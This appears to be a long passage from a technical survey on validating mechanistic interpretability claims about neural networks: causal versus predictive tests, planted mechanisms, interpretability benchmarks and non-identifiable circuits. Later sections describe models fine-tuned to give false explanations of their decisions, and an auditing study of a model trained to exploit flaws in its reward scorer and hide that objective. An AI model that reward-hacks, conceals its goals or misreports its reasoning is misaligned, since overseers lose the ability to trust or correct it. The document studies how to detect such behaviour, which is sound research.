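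Li and colleagues varied the number of layers, the number of heads, the weight decay, the initial weights and the order of the data. Every network was at least 99% accurate on strings like those in training, but their answers differed on strings with equal counts and incorrect nesting. Sixty-six networks classified all of these as true, as the counting rule requires. About a tenth classified at least 90% of them as false, as the nesting rule requires. Another 18, all with one layer and no weight decay, classified them by their first symbol. These networks can't have used that rule on strings like those in training, because it gets half of the false ones wrong. A leftover mechanism with no visible effect in ordinary tests therefore seems to have taken over on the new strings.

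#### Reading the rule from attention

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues looked at attention from the last token on familiar strings. In "())(", the number of opening brackets minus closing ones runs 1, 0, −1, 0, so the third symbol violates the nesting rule. Some heads give such symbols clearly more or clearly less attention than the others. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of symbol.

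There were two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the string ends with too many closing brackets, and otherwise attend more to the other symbols. Most networks with hierarchical heads had only the sign-matching type.

Among networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head called most of the badly nested strings false. The sign missed 32% of the networks that did so. The researchers also tested predictors on networks that had played no part in fitting them, with these AUCs for picking out the networks that follow the nesting rule:

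| Predictor | Random held-out networks | Networks with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Number of layers and heads, and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The 0.85 falls short of the baseline, which uses only the training settings and nothing from inside the network. Internal evidence is useful when the settings are new, because the baseline then does little better than guessing. Even then, the general statistics did as well as the hierarchical heads, so the predictions don't depend on understanding what those heads do.

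#### When a predictive head works against the rule

Li and colleagues then made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. If hierarchical heads implement the nesting rule, this change should make networks that have them follow the rule less closely. It did so in networks with violation-detecting heads. But networks with sign-matching heads followed the rule more closely, which suggests that these heads suppress the rule even though their presence predicts that a network will follow it. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

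The paper's appendix shows that this result depends on how heads are classified. It holds when the researchers classify heads by their attention on the new strings. When they classify heads by their attention on familiar strings, as they did to make the predictions, ablation tends to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switch to favouring violations on new strings, which may explain part of the difference. Heads classified on new strings do predict the nesting rule about equally well, so the conflict between prediction and cause is real, but it doesn't apply to every head used to make the original predictions.

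The reversal also didn't recur in a second task, in which 79 language models turned statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that moves the main verb's auxiliary asks "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" A model that moves the first auxiliary starts with "Doesn't" instead. Heads that attend to the main auxiliary on familiar sentences predicted the choice with an AUC of 0.76, and ablating them changed almost nothing. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general rule.

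### Registering predictions about new networks

Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, presented at ICML in 2026, combines both kinds of test in a procedure called Predict-Intervene-Validate. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it on new networks, then intervenes with suitable controls, and finally tests whether the claim holds in a different setting without adjusting the method.

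Bugaud applied the procedure to Elman networks, an old, simple type that reads its input one step at a time and keeps an internal state. The proposed mechanism involves dimensions of this state that don't vary with the input. On 300 newly trained networks, the registered prediction had an AUC of 0.97. At the cutoff chosen in advance, 97.8% of positive predictions were correct, and the method found 92.0% of positive cases. Editing the weights broke the mechanism in all 393 attempts, and the claim held in all 160 tests on a version of the problem 12.5 times larger.

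If those 160 tests are independent, the true success rate is above about 98% with 95% confidence. It is more reassuring, though, that 13 of Bugaud's 15 candidate hypotheses failed the thresholds set beforehand. This shows that the procedure can reject plausible ideas, which few studies of a single favoured explanation can show. The procedure has been demonstrated only this once so far, on a far simpler kind of network than a language model.

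### Circuit stability

The predictions above rely on knowing what some component does. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes a way to predict generalization without this knowledge, by checking whether a network uses the same circuit for different versions of a task. Sun argues that a network with a separate method for each input length will have no method for some lengths, because its capacity is finite.

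Sun scores each connection by the change in performance when it is ablated. The circuit's stability is the average rank correlation between the scores for two versions of the task. If the same connections are the most important in both, the correlation is close to 1.

Sun compared 64 versions of addition, with one to eight digits in each number, in the language model Gemma-2-2b. The circuits differed depending on whether the longer number came first, although the order shouldn't matter. The model solved 70% of problems that added a two-digit number to a six-digit one, but only 47% with the order reversed. It solved 67% of problems with two six-digit numbers, but 22% when the second number had seven digits.

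Before interpreting the correlation, a researcher has to know which versions of a task require the same computation, because circuits should be similar only for those versions. Brackets make no difference in an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value, so a network should process it the same way with or without them. Another small model, phi-1.5, used different circuits for the two forms, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits again differed, as they should in this case, and accuracy was stable.

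These results show that stability and generalisation often go together, but they are weak evidence that one can predict the other. Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same versions of each task, so nothing was held out. Sun also didn't compare stability with a simple baseline such as the number of digits, which would predict much of the decline in accuracy. Different circuits can carry out the same algorithm, so low stability doesn't prove that the network has changed its method.

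### Can a model be right for the wrong reasons?

Li and colleagues' sign-matching heads raise the question of whether a mechanistic model that predicts well but misstates the causes counts as validated. The answer depends partly on an old dispute in the philosophy of science. Realists believe a successful theory should describe things that exist and what they do, while instrumentalists believe a theory's job is to predict what people can observe.

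Li and colleagues take the instrumentalist side. They compare their work to genetics, where researchers found that red hair correlates with a different response to painkillers without showing that one causes the other. In their view, a head can be a trace of the rule a network follows even if the network doesn't use that head to follow it. A claim about the network's algorithm can therefore be right even if the claim about its parts is wrong.

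They also argue that causal tests are less trustworthy than they seem. Making attention uniform reduced their networks' accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones. The two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). An ablation on familiar inputs could thus miss a part that matters on new ones. In a similar problem from biology, gene editing with CRISPR can activate a tumour-suppressing gene, so the cells that survive are disproportionately ones in which that gene's response is faulty.

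A realist can reply that a correlation can stop holding without warning. The training settings predicted the bracket rule better than anything inside the networks did, but they were nearly useless when the settings were new. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that probes that did not use the mechanism lost much of their accuracy when the inputs changed. Causes also matter when altering a network. Someone who removed sign-matching heads to weaken the nesting rule could strengthen it instead.

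The realist answer is right for mechanistic models as this reference defines them, because these models include claims about which parts produce the behaviour. Good predictions can't validate those claims if interventions contradict them. More modestly, they can still show that a certain internal pattern reliably indicates a certain behaviour within the population tested. That may be enough to decide which networks need closer inspection.

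To distinguish the two claims, *Position* (2026) suggests that researchers who make causal claims state the assumptions that connect their evidence to their conclusion, for example that the effect of a patch didn't travel through a dormant path. It also considers the view that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Researchers who hold this view can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language, but then they can't say that a component produces the behaviour.

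### Carrying a finding to another network

Most published circuits come from one network or a few, and readers naturally want to apply them to others. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that this makes no sense for a claim such as "heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 track noun phrases". The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so another training run has no reason to put the same function in the same place. The claim has to describe something that two networks could share. Trott suggests five possibilities:

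- Function: removing the parts has the same effect in both networks.
- Development: the parts appear at a similar stage of training.
- Position: they sit at a similar depth.
- Relations: they connect to each other and to other parts in a similar way.
- Configuration: their weights have similar properties.

Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, in four sizes of the Pythia language model with nine seeds each. The heads appeared at almost the same point in training across seeds of the same size. Timing was also similar across sizes, although the heads appeared earlier and developed faster in larger models. This is good evidence for a shared pattern of development, but Trott measured only attention and didn't intervene, so the results don't establish that the heads share a function.

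Such consistency may be easier to find in very simple heads. In Li and colleagues' study, all one-layer networks with weight decay followed the counting rule, and all two-layer networks with the strongest weight decay followed the nesting rule. Three-layer networks varied widely. Changing only the initial weights or the order of the data could shift the share of badly nested strings classified as false by more than 90 percentage points. Equal performance on familiar inputs is therefore a poor reason to assume that two networks share a mechanism, even if they have the same architecture and training data.

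The number of networks tested limits the claim in the same way as the number of inputs does. Nanda and colleagues found waves in all five of the networks they trained on modular addition. With 95% confidence, this shows only that more than about 55% of networks trained that way use waves. Finding waves in fifteen out of fifteen networks would raise this lower bound to about 82%. Neither figure applies to other architectures or training procedures.

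*FlyHack* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about networks whose wiring follows a map of the fly's visual system. Even with this constraint, the circuits that met a given criterion differed between separately trained networks. The paper recommends stating the family of networks, the intervention, the way of representing the circuit and the particular trained network for which a mechanistic claim holds.

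A researcher who wants to go beyond that list can begin with a prediction that is easy to test, as Gao and colleagues did when they gave long lists to dense networks. If the predicted failure doesn't appear, the finding probably doesn't apply to the second network, and the researcher has learned this without tracing a circuit. If the failure does appear, the researcher still has to intervene in the second network to learn whether the cause is the same.

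## Testing the methods on networks whose mechanism is known

When a prediction about a language model fails, researchers often can't tell whether their mechanistic model is wrong or the method they used to build it is unreliable. To learn more about the method, they can first try it on a network whose mechanism they already know. They can also use such networks to check whether a test is too strict. Both hard-coded circuits passed all of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so a correct circuit can pass them.

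Researchers usually know the mechanism because somebody planted it. (Another source of known answers is to try every intervention in a network, as a later section describes for a model of the fly.)

### Three ways to plant a mechanism

The surest way to know a network's mechanism is to calculate its weights instead of training them. Tracr, which researchers at DeepMind released in 2023, does this for short programs written in a language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. One such program calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", as in Miller and colleagues' example. An MLP writes 1 at each "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head then averages these numbers over all positions so far. For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

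The mechanism of a compiled network is known, but the compiler gives each variable its own direction, whereas trained networks often mix several variables in the same neurons. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on trained ones.

InterpBench, a set of small transformers that Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a compromise between networks compiled from programs and networks trained in the ordinary way. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of a known program to particular components. They then trained the network to respect that assignment by running interchange interventions on these components and adjusting the weights until the network gave the answers that the program predicts. This reverses distributed alignment search (DAS), because the alignment stays fixed while the network changes. Training also penalises any effect from swapping the activations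 of components outside the planned circuit.

The weights of these networks come from training, as in ordinary networks, but the researcher's certainty about the mechanism now depends on how well the training worked. The penalty on outside components probably also prevents the redundancy that makes natural networks hard to study, such as the backup heads in the IOI circuit. The networks are also small. Mueller and colleagues trained one to implement a simplified version of the IOI circuit, with six layers of four heads and a residual stream of 64 numbers. Training took 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

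The third way is to train an existing language model further, or fine-tune it, until it follows a secret rule. This is the most realistic of the three because the network is a real language model. But the researchers know only the rule, so they can check whether a method finds the inputs that matter, not whether it finds the right components.

### Checking the score against a known circuit

When the circuit is known, researchers can also check the score they use to choose between circuits. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten InterpBench networks and four published circuits from ordinary language models, including IOI. They altered each circuit without changing its size, replacing between one component and 75% of them. They then compared pairs of circuits on faithfulness, based on the KL divergence on 100 prompts, and on how often the circuit gave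 the full network's answer on 100 new prompts, with resampled activations outside the circuit.

On the second measure, the planted circuits agreed with their networks on at least 97% of answers. But in one InterpBench network, faithfulness with zero ablation gave the worse circuit the better score in 72% of comparisons between the planted circuit and an altered one. On average, the circuit with the better score agreed with the network 61 percentage points less often. With resampling, the worse circuit got the better score in only 1% of comparisons for this network.

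The second measure itself uses resampling, so it favours resampling over zeros. Which of the two ablations to believe is clearer here than in an ordinary network, because every altered circuit lacks part of the planted mechanism. Resampling also made errors when Geng and colleagues compared altered circuits with each other, picking the worse one in 0.7 to 16.3% of pairs, depending on the InterpBench network. Among circuits that four common search methods found in the ordinary language models, it picked the worse one in 13 to 24% of pairs. A better search can't fix this, since the search may discard the better circuit after finding it.

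Knowing the circuit also lets researchers see what kinds of mistakes a search makes. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three methods on 16 InterpBench networks. Between 72 and 81% of each method's errors were real connections it missed, and the rest were connections it wrongly included.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) compares methods on a common set of tasks and networks. It has two tracks, one for finding circuits and one for finding where a network stores a variable. Both use IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The second track also uses RAVEL, a task of recalling facts about cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B.

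Only one part of the benchmark, the small IOI network described above, has a known answer. There, the score is the AUC for telling connections in the planted circuit from those outside it. The other parts measure faithfulness or interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), so a method can rank first on them without finding the true mechanism.

#### Finding circuits

A method's faithfulness depends on how large a circuit it may keep, so MIB tests circuits with between 0.1% and 100% of the connections. If *f*(*k*) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share *k* of the connections, the two scores are

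CPR = ∫ *f*(*k*) d*k*
CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*k*)| d*k*

both taken from *k* = 0 to 1. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) rewards circuits that behave like the full network, and 0 is best. A method whose circuits all had a faithfulness of 1.5 would have a CPR of 1.5 and a CMD of 0.5. One whose circuits all had 0.9 would lose on CPR (0.9) but win on CMD (0.1).

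CMD is a better score than CPR for validating a mechanistic model, because it counts overshooting the network as an error. Using CMD instead of CPR can reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their own method with another, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because its circuits overshot the network, but its average CMD was worse, at about 0.92 compared with 0.24 for their method.

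The methods that did best in MIB's own comparison are versions of attribution patching, the fast gradient-based approximation that most circuit searches use. Attribution patching estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change. The estimate can be wrong when the response levels off. Suppose the output equals the activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that. Patching the activation from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Averaging the gradient over the path from 0 to 2 gives 0.5, so the estimated drop is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. Methods with "integrated gradients" use this average, and the version that varies the network's inputs had the best results overall on both CPR and CMD.

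The table compares results for IOI in the small network and in GPT-2 small.

| Method | Planted circuit, AUC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching with averages as replacements | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients, varying the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
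| Integrated gradients, varying the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at finding the planted circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, or that the effect of patching one connection at a time poorly predicts the effect of patching many together. Using averages as replacements scored poorly on faithfulness in GPT-2 small but found the planted circuit better than most methods. These results give little reason to assume that the most faithful method is also the best at recovering mechanisms, though the two columns come from different networks and one small network is not enough to overturn the benchmark's ranking.

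#### Finding variables

In the second track, DAS did best in most cases, while sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons. For example, DAS had an average IIA of 77% for the variable that represents the position of the correct answer in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, compared with 63% for neurons and 51% for sparse autoencoder features. DAS has an advantage here because it learns its directions from the high-level model's predictions, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features without them.

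A failure is hard to interpret when nobody knows the network's mechanism, as in the arithmetic task. The high-level model has a variable for carrying the one, as in adding 17 and 25 by hand. No method found good evidence of this variable in Gemma, and the best IIA in any layer of Llama was 65%. Mueller and colleagues say these models may have no such variable, or may store it in a nonlinear way that the methods can't find.

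#### Later submissions

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a round of submissions to MIB, which remains open to new methods. One team averaged the scores of several circuit-finding methods and achieved a CPR of 2.43 for IOI in GPT-2 small, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. Another removed connections whose effect changed sign between resampled datasets. This generally gave good CMD scores, but it did worse than integrated gradients on multiple-choice questions in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14. None of the submissions has a reported score on the planted circuit.

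To find variables, one team added nonlinear steps to DAS. Average IIA for a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%, but a simple nonlinear version did no better than DAS on the carry variable. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the network. A planted mechanism would be a good test of this, because researchers could also search for variables they know the network does not use.

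### Pando: predicting a hidden rule

Researchers can also use networks with planted rules to test whether examining a network's internals helps someone predict its behaviour. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B, each fine-tuned to make yes-or-no decisions using its own hidden rule.

The decisions were about buying a car, choosing a film or judging whether a request violates a policy. Each input had ten named fields, five binary and five numeric. The rule was a decision tree that used one to four of these fields. A hypothetical two-field rule might be to buy a used car if it costs less than 20,000 dollars and a new one if it costs less than 50,000. The researchers kept only networks that followed their rule on more than 95% of test inputs.

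#### The elicitation confounder

Suppose an auditor uses a sparse autoencoder and concludes that a network's decision depends on the price. If the auditor could have learned this by asking the network, the autoencoder has added nothing. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the possibility that questioning a model would provide the same benefit as inspecting its internals.

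They express the point as a limit on what any tool can add. Let *I* be the information that the tool's output gives about the network's decision on a new input, beyond what the labelled examples, the network's own explanation and the new input already give. Then

best accuracy with the tool − best accuracy without it ≤ √(*I*/2)

If the explanation already contains everything the tool reveals, *I* is zero and so is the possible gain. Otherwise the limit is not very useful, because it allows a gain of five percentage points even when *I* is only 0.007 bits.

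To control for the confounder, they trained a third of the networks to explain their decisions correctly, a third only to make the decisions, and a third to give a false explanation based on fields that the real rule doesn't use. For example, a network that decides by the level of oversight might learn the explanation that the user was unauthorised.

#### The contest

Every method was given the same ten randomly chosen inputs with the network's decisions, and had to predict the network's decisions on 90 others. GPT-5.1 read the ten examples along with the output of one tool and wrote a rule, which GPT-4.1 then applied to the other inputs. In the "asking" condition, the network completed a sentence that began with its decision followed by "because".

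One of the gradient methods measures how strongly the preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each field's tokens. The other, relevance patching, changes how the gradient passes back through the network to better estimate each field's contribution. The sparse autoencoder method returned the features with the largest gradient-based effects, and circuit tracing produced a graph of features like those in Ameisen and colleagues' work.

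| Held-out accuracy (%) | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the network | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

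When the network had learned to explain itself truthfully, asking was the best method. When its explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods added about 3 to 5 percentage points to what the examples alone gave. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Each figure has a 90% margin of about two points, so the gain from plain gradients is less certain than the gain from relevance patching. (The methods saw the same examples from the same networks, which makes differences between them somewhat more reliable than the margins suggest.)

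The method in the last row doesn't use the network's internals. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that disagree with the ten examples, and takes a vote among the rest. It did about as well as plain gradients, and almost as well as relevance patching when explanations were false. It has an unfair advantage because it considers only decision trees and the rule is one, but its success suggests that GPT-5.1 didn't get everything it could from the examples. Some of the gradient methods' benefit may therefore be available without access to the network's internals.

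The gradient methods were better at finding which fields matter than at predicting decisions. Zhong and colleagues scored how well the fields were identified with F1, which is high only if the written rule names most of the right fields and few wrong ones. Relevance patching raised F1 to 78%, from 62% without explanations. But a tree with four fields makes up to 15 comparisons, and knowing the fields isn't enough to determine the thresholds. For these trees, even relevance patching was only 61% accurate.

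#### Why most of the tools didn't help

Zhong and colleagues argue that most tools show what the input is about, not what the network does with it. In one network, the decision depended only on the field for whether a car was new or used. Sparse autoencoder features responded to the car's condition, but also to car models, the BMW brand and vehicle safety. The features did not indicate that only the condition affected the decision.

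They tested this explanation by asking what determines the importance score each tool gives a field. For relevance patching, whether the field was in the rule explained 56% of the variance beyond what the field's name and value explained. The figure was 19% for plain gradients and at most about 2% for the other tools. For the logit lens, which converts the activations of earlier layers into token scores, which field was being scored explained 47% of the variance.

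This is good evidence about the gradient methods but weaker evidence about the others. Most of the scores for sparse autoencoders depended on whether a feature's automatic description mentioned the field, so a useful feature with a poor description would not count. The analysis also left out circuit tracing. In the contest, GPT-5.1 received a filtered and shortened graph and had to infer the rule from it, without the interventions that Ameisen and colleagues use to test a graph. The poor result is therefore stronger evidence against reading a graph without interventions than against the full method.

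An AI agent searched for a better method, trying 78 variations over about 25 hours. It gained only one or two points over relevance patching, mostly within the margin of error.

#### How far the result extends

Gemma-2-2B is a small model, and its rules were shallow and used fields stated openly in the prompt. An auditor of a commercial model might face a rule about something that no single word expresses. But the auditor could also choose which questions to ask, whereas Pando used ten randomly chosen inputs. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail in an easy setting are unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

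That is plausible but not certain, because a planted rule can also be harder to find than a natural one. The sparse autoencoders and transcoders were trained on Gemma before it was fine-tuned, so they may have had no feature for the new rule, whereas they might have one for a behaviour from the original training. The researchers mixed ordinary text into the fine-tuning to keep the network closer to the original. This didn't help, but that result doesn't settle how well the tools would work on behaviour that a network learned in its original training.

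### Looking for a hidden objective

Auditing exercises use planted mechanisms in a more realistic way. In the best-known, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what it had learned. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

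This result looks better for sparse autoencoders than Pando's, but the exercise wasn't designed to measure what they add. The successful teams also had the training data, so the fourth team's failure doesn't show that looking inside the network made the difference. Zhong and colleagues make a similar criticism of later audit benchmarks, which don't control what the model will say about itself or limit how many questions an investigator may ask. They note that simple questioning can be hard to beat in tests where investigators try to extract a secret from a model.

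Another difference between the tasks may favour sparse autoencoders in an audit. A hidden objective has a subject, and a feature whose description mentions that subject can give an investigator a lead. In Pando, the investigator already knows the ten possible subjects and must find out which of them affect the decision. But a lead isn't enough to reach the right conclusion. According to Zhong and colleagues, AuditBench, a 2026 benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, found a gap between uncovering relevant evidence with a tool and interpreting it correctly.

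## When several mechanistic models fit the same evidence

When researchers plant a mechanism in a network, they know which description of it is right, but in an ordinary network, several mechanistic models may pass every test they apply. Identifiability means that the evidence and criteria in use leave only one acceptable explanation. Without it, more tests of the same kind don't help, because the remaining models agree on those too.

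### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could search the possible explanations exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Simpler logical steps can produce XOR in several ways, such as

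(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)
(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

A mechanistic model has to specify which steps the network takes and where. Some researchers find a circuit and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification (IOI). Others start from an algorithm and look for its variables in the network, as Wu and colleagues did for Alpaca. Méloux and colleagues tried both approaches.

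To find the circuit before interpreting it, they ran every possible part of the network by itself and kept the 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then gave each neuron in a circuit a logical role by dividing its activations into low (0) and high (1). The invented numbers below show why more than one role can fit.

| Inputs *a*, *b* | Activation | Value if the cut is at 0.5 | Value if the cut is at 1.5 |
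|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes "*a* or *b*" with the lower cutoff and "*a* and *b*" with the higher one. Either interpretation is acceptable as long as the roles of the later neurons fit it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

To identify the algorithm before its location, the team took two algorithms for XOR and searched all groups of neurons for ones that might represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 alignments with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including some for each algorithm. The team therefore couldn't tell from the perfect scores which algorithm the network used or where it was located.

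Some of these competing models differ less than they seem to. The neuron in the table counts how many inputs are 1, and a mechanistic model that allowed three values would cover both roles. The circuit-first interpretations only had to fit recorded activations, so swapping activations might rule some of them out. The 159 alignments are harder to dismiss because they had already passed that kind of test.

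As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. But no network had only one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had only one perfect alignment. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one either.

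### An alignment that can match anything

The 159 alignments assigned variables to groups of neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more flexible because it can rotate the activations first, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't restrict alignments to rotations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that an alignment that may use any reversible function can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with perfect IIA.

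The proof's two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that at every layer some activations lead to each possible output. The proof also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

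The price-range task shows roughly why the result holds. Suppose that a network answers by measuring how far the price is from the midpoint, and a researcher wants to show that it computes *above* and *below* instead. Each prompt has its own activations, so an unrestricted alignment function can identify the prompt from them, work out *above* and *below*, and write the two values into separate coordinates. After a swap, the reverse function has to turn the new combination of values back into activations. If both variables are now true, it can supply any activations that make the network answer Yes. Every swap then gives the predicted answer, even though the comparisons took place in the alignment function and not in the network.

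Sutter and colleagues also trained such alignments, using small reversible neural networks. On the matching-pairs task, they reached an IIA above 0.80 in a network with random weights. For IOI, their high-level causal model had one variable, which records whether the first or the second name is the repeated one. They achieved an IIA of 1.00 in Pythia language models with random weights, which cannot do the task at all. (This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task.)

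A more flexible alignment can also weaken claims about where a network stores a variable. With rotation alignments, the equality variables in a trained matching-pairs network became much harder to find in the third layer, which suggests that the network no longer stores them separately there. With the flexible alignment, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was nearly perfect in every layer.

The usual reply is that researchers must restrict the alignment, for example to rotations. In Pythia-410M, a linear alignment approached perfect IIA only once training was complete, and its score roughly followed the network's own accuracy, while the most flexible alignment scored nearly perfectly from the start. But restricting the alignment to linear maps is only justified if the network stores the variable linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. The linear alignment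 may also have learned part of the task itself, because its IIA was sometimes higher than the network's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear alignments when there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity, though they concede that nobody has a principled way to do this.

Held-out data offers some protection, because the theorem establishes only that a perfect alignment exists, not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples or will work on new ones. In the IOI test, IIA was low on names that were absent from training, a problem that an ordinary test set with the same names as training had not exposed. Anyone using a nonlinear alignment should therefore hold out whole categories, such as names, and also run the random-network control described earlier.

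### Many circuits for one computation

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* looked for the same problem in five pretrained Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to copy the target as the next word. The researchers varied how common the words were, which doesn't change the rule. On each model, they ran a circuit search three times for each of four frequency ranges and a mixed sample, which gave 75 circuits in total.

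The circuits looked specialised. In the largest model, those for the rarest words kept 3.2% of the network's connections and those for the most common words 2.5%, and circuits for different ranges had less than half of their connections in common. The researchers then tested whether the differences affected what the circuits do. These are the results for the largest model:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
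| How much do two circuits for the same frequency range overlap? (Jaccard index) | 0.385 |
| How much do circuits for different ranges overlap? | 0.366 |
| What share of connections recur in all three searches for one range? | 21 to 27% |
| How much do connections found for only one range help on other ranges, compared with their own? | 97% as much |
| How much of the circuits' accuracy do the connections common to all five conditions recover? | 14% |
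| How much do connections found in at least three of the five conditions recover? | At least 99% |

Repeating the search on words of the same frequency changed the circuit almost as much as switching to words of a different frequency. The connections that looked specific to rare words worked nearly as well on common ones. Swapping internal activations between rare-word and common-word prompts also worked as well as swapping them between prompts in the same frequency range.

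The circuits aren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits for common words were 72% accurate on rarer ones. The paper attributes this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That seems plausible, because in a second task, on grammar, rare-word circuits were not consistently larger and the accuracy difference was reversed in four of the five models.

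A failure to find specialised mechanisms would mean little if the tests couldn't detect them. The researchers therefore trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different parts, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by only 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

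These results are good evidence that a search can pick different connections for one computation. They are weaker evidence that the network contains several complete mechanisms, which would be a form of the degeneracy that biologists find in animals. Removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%, so no independent second circuit performed the computation in its place.

#### Scoring by node or by edge

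The way researchers score circuits can hide these differences. A circuit search selects edges, which are the connections between a model's components, or nodes. Scoring by edge keeps only the selected edges, while scoring by node keeps every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. If a circuit includes three of a head's 200 outgoing edges, scoring by node leaves all 200 intact.

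The paper scored the connections common to all five conditions by edge and by node. Across the five models, their accuracy was 12 to 62% by edge and 51 to 99% by node. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Someone who scored only by node could conclude that these connections are nearly the whole mechanism, even though most of the accuracy comes from connections that the search had not selected. The node score is still useful for claims about which components matter, but it cannot show how they connect.

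### Neuron sets that can replace each other

Yavuz studied a similar problem for neurons, using two-step questions like the Dallas example, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from a simpler question whose answer is the intermediate step (here, France). In three small language models, this made the model rank the intermediate step above the right answer on 28 of 32 questions. Replacing 12 random neurons never had this effect.

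Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all.

| Model | Questions on which all 12 neurons flip the answer | Smallest subset that flips it | Questions on which two subsets with no neuron in common each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
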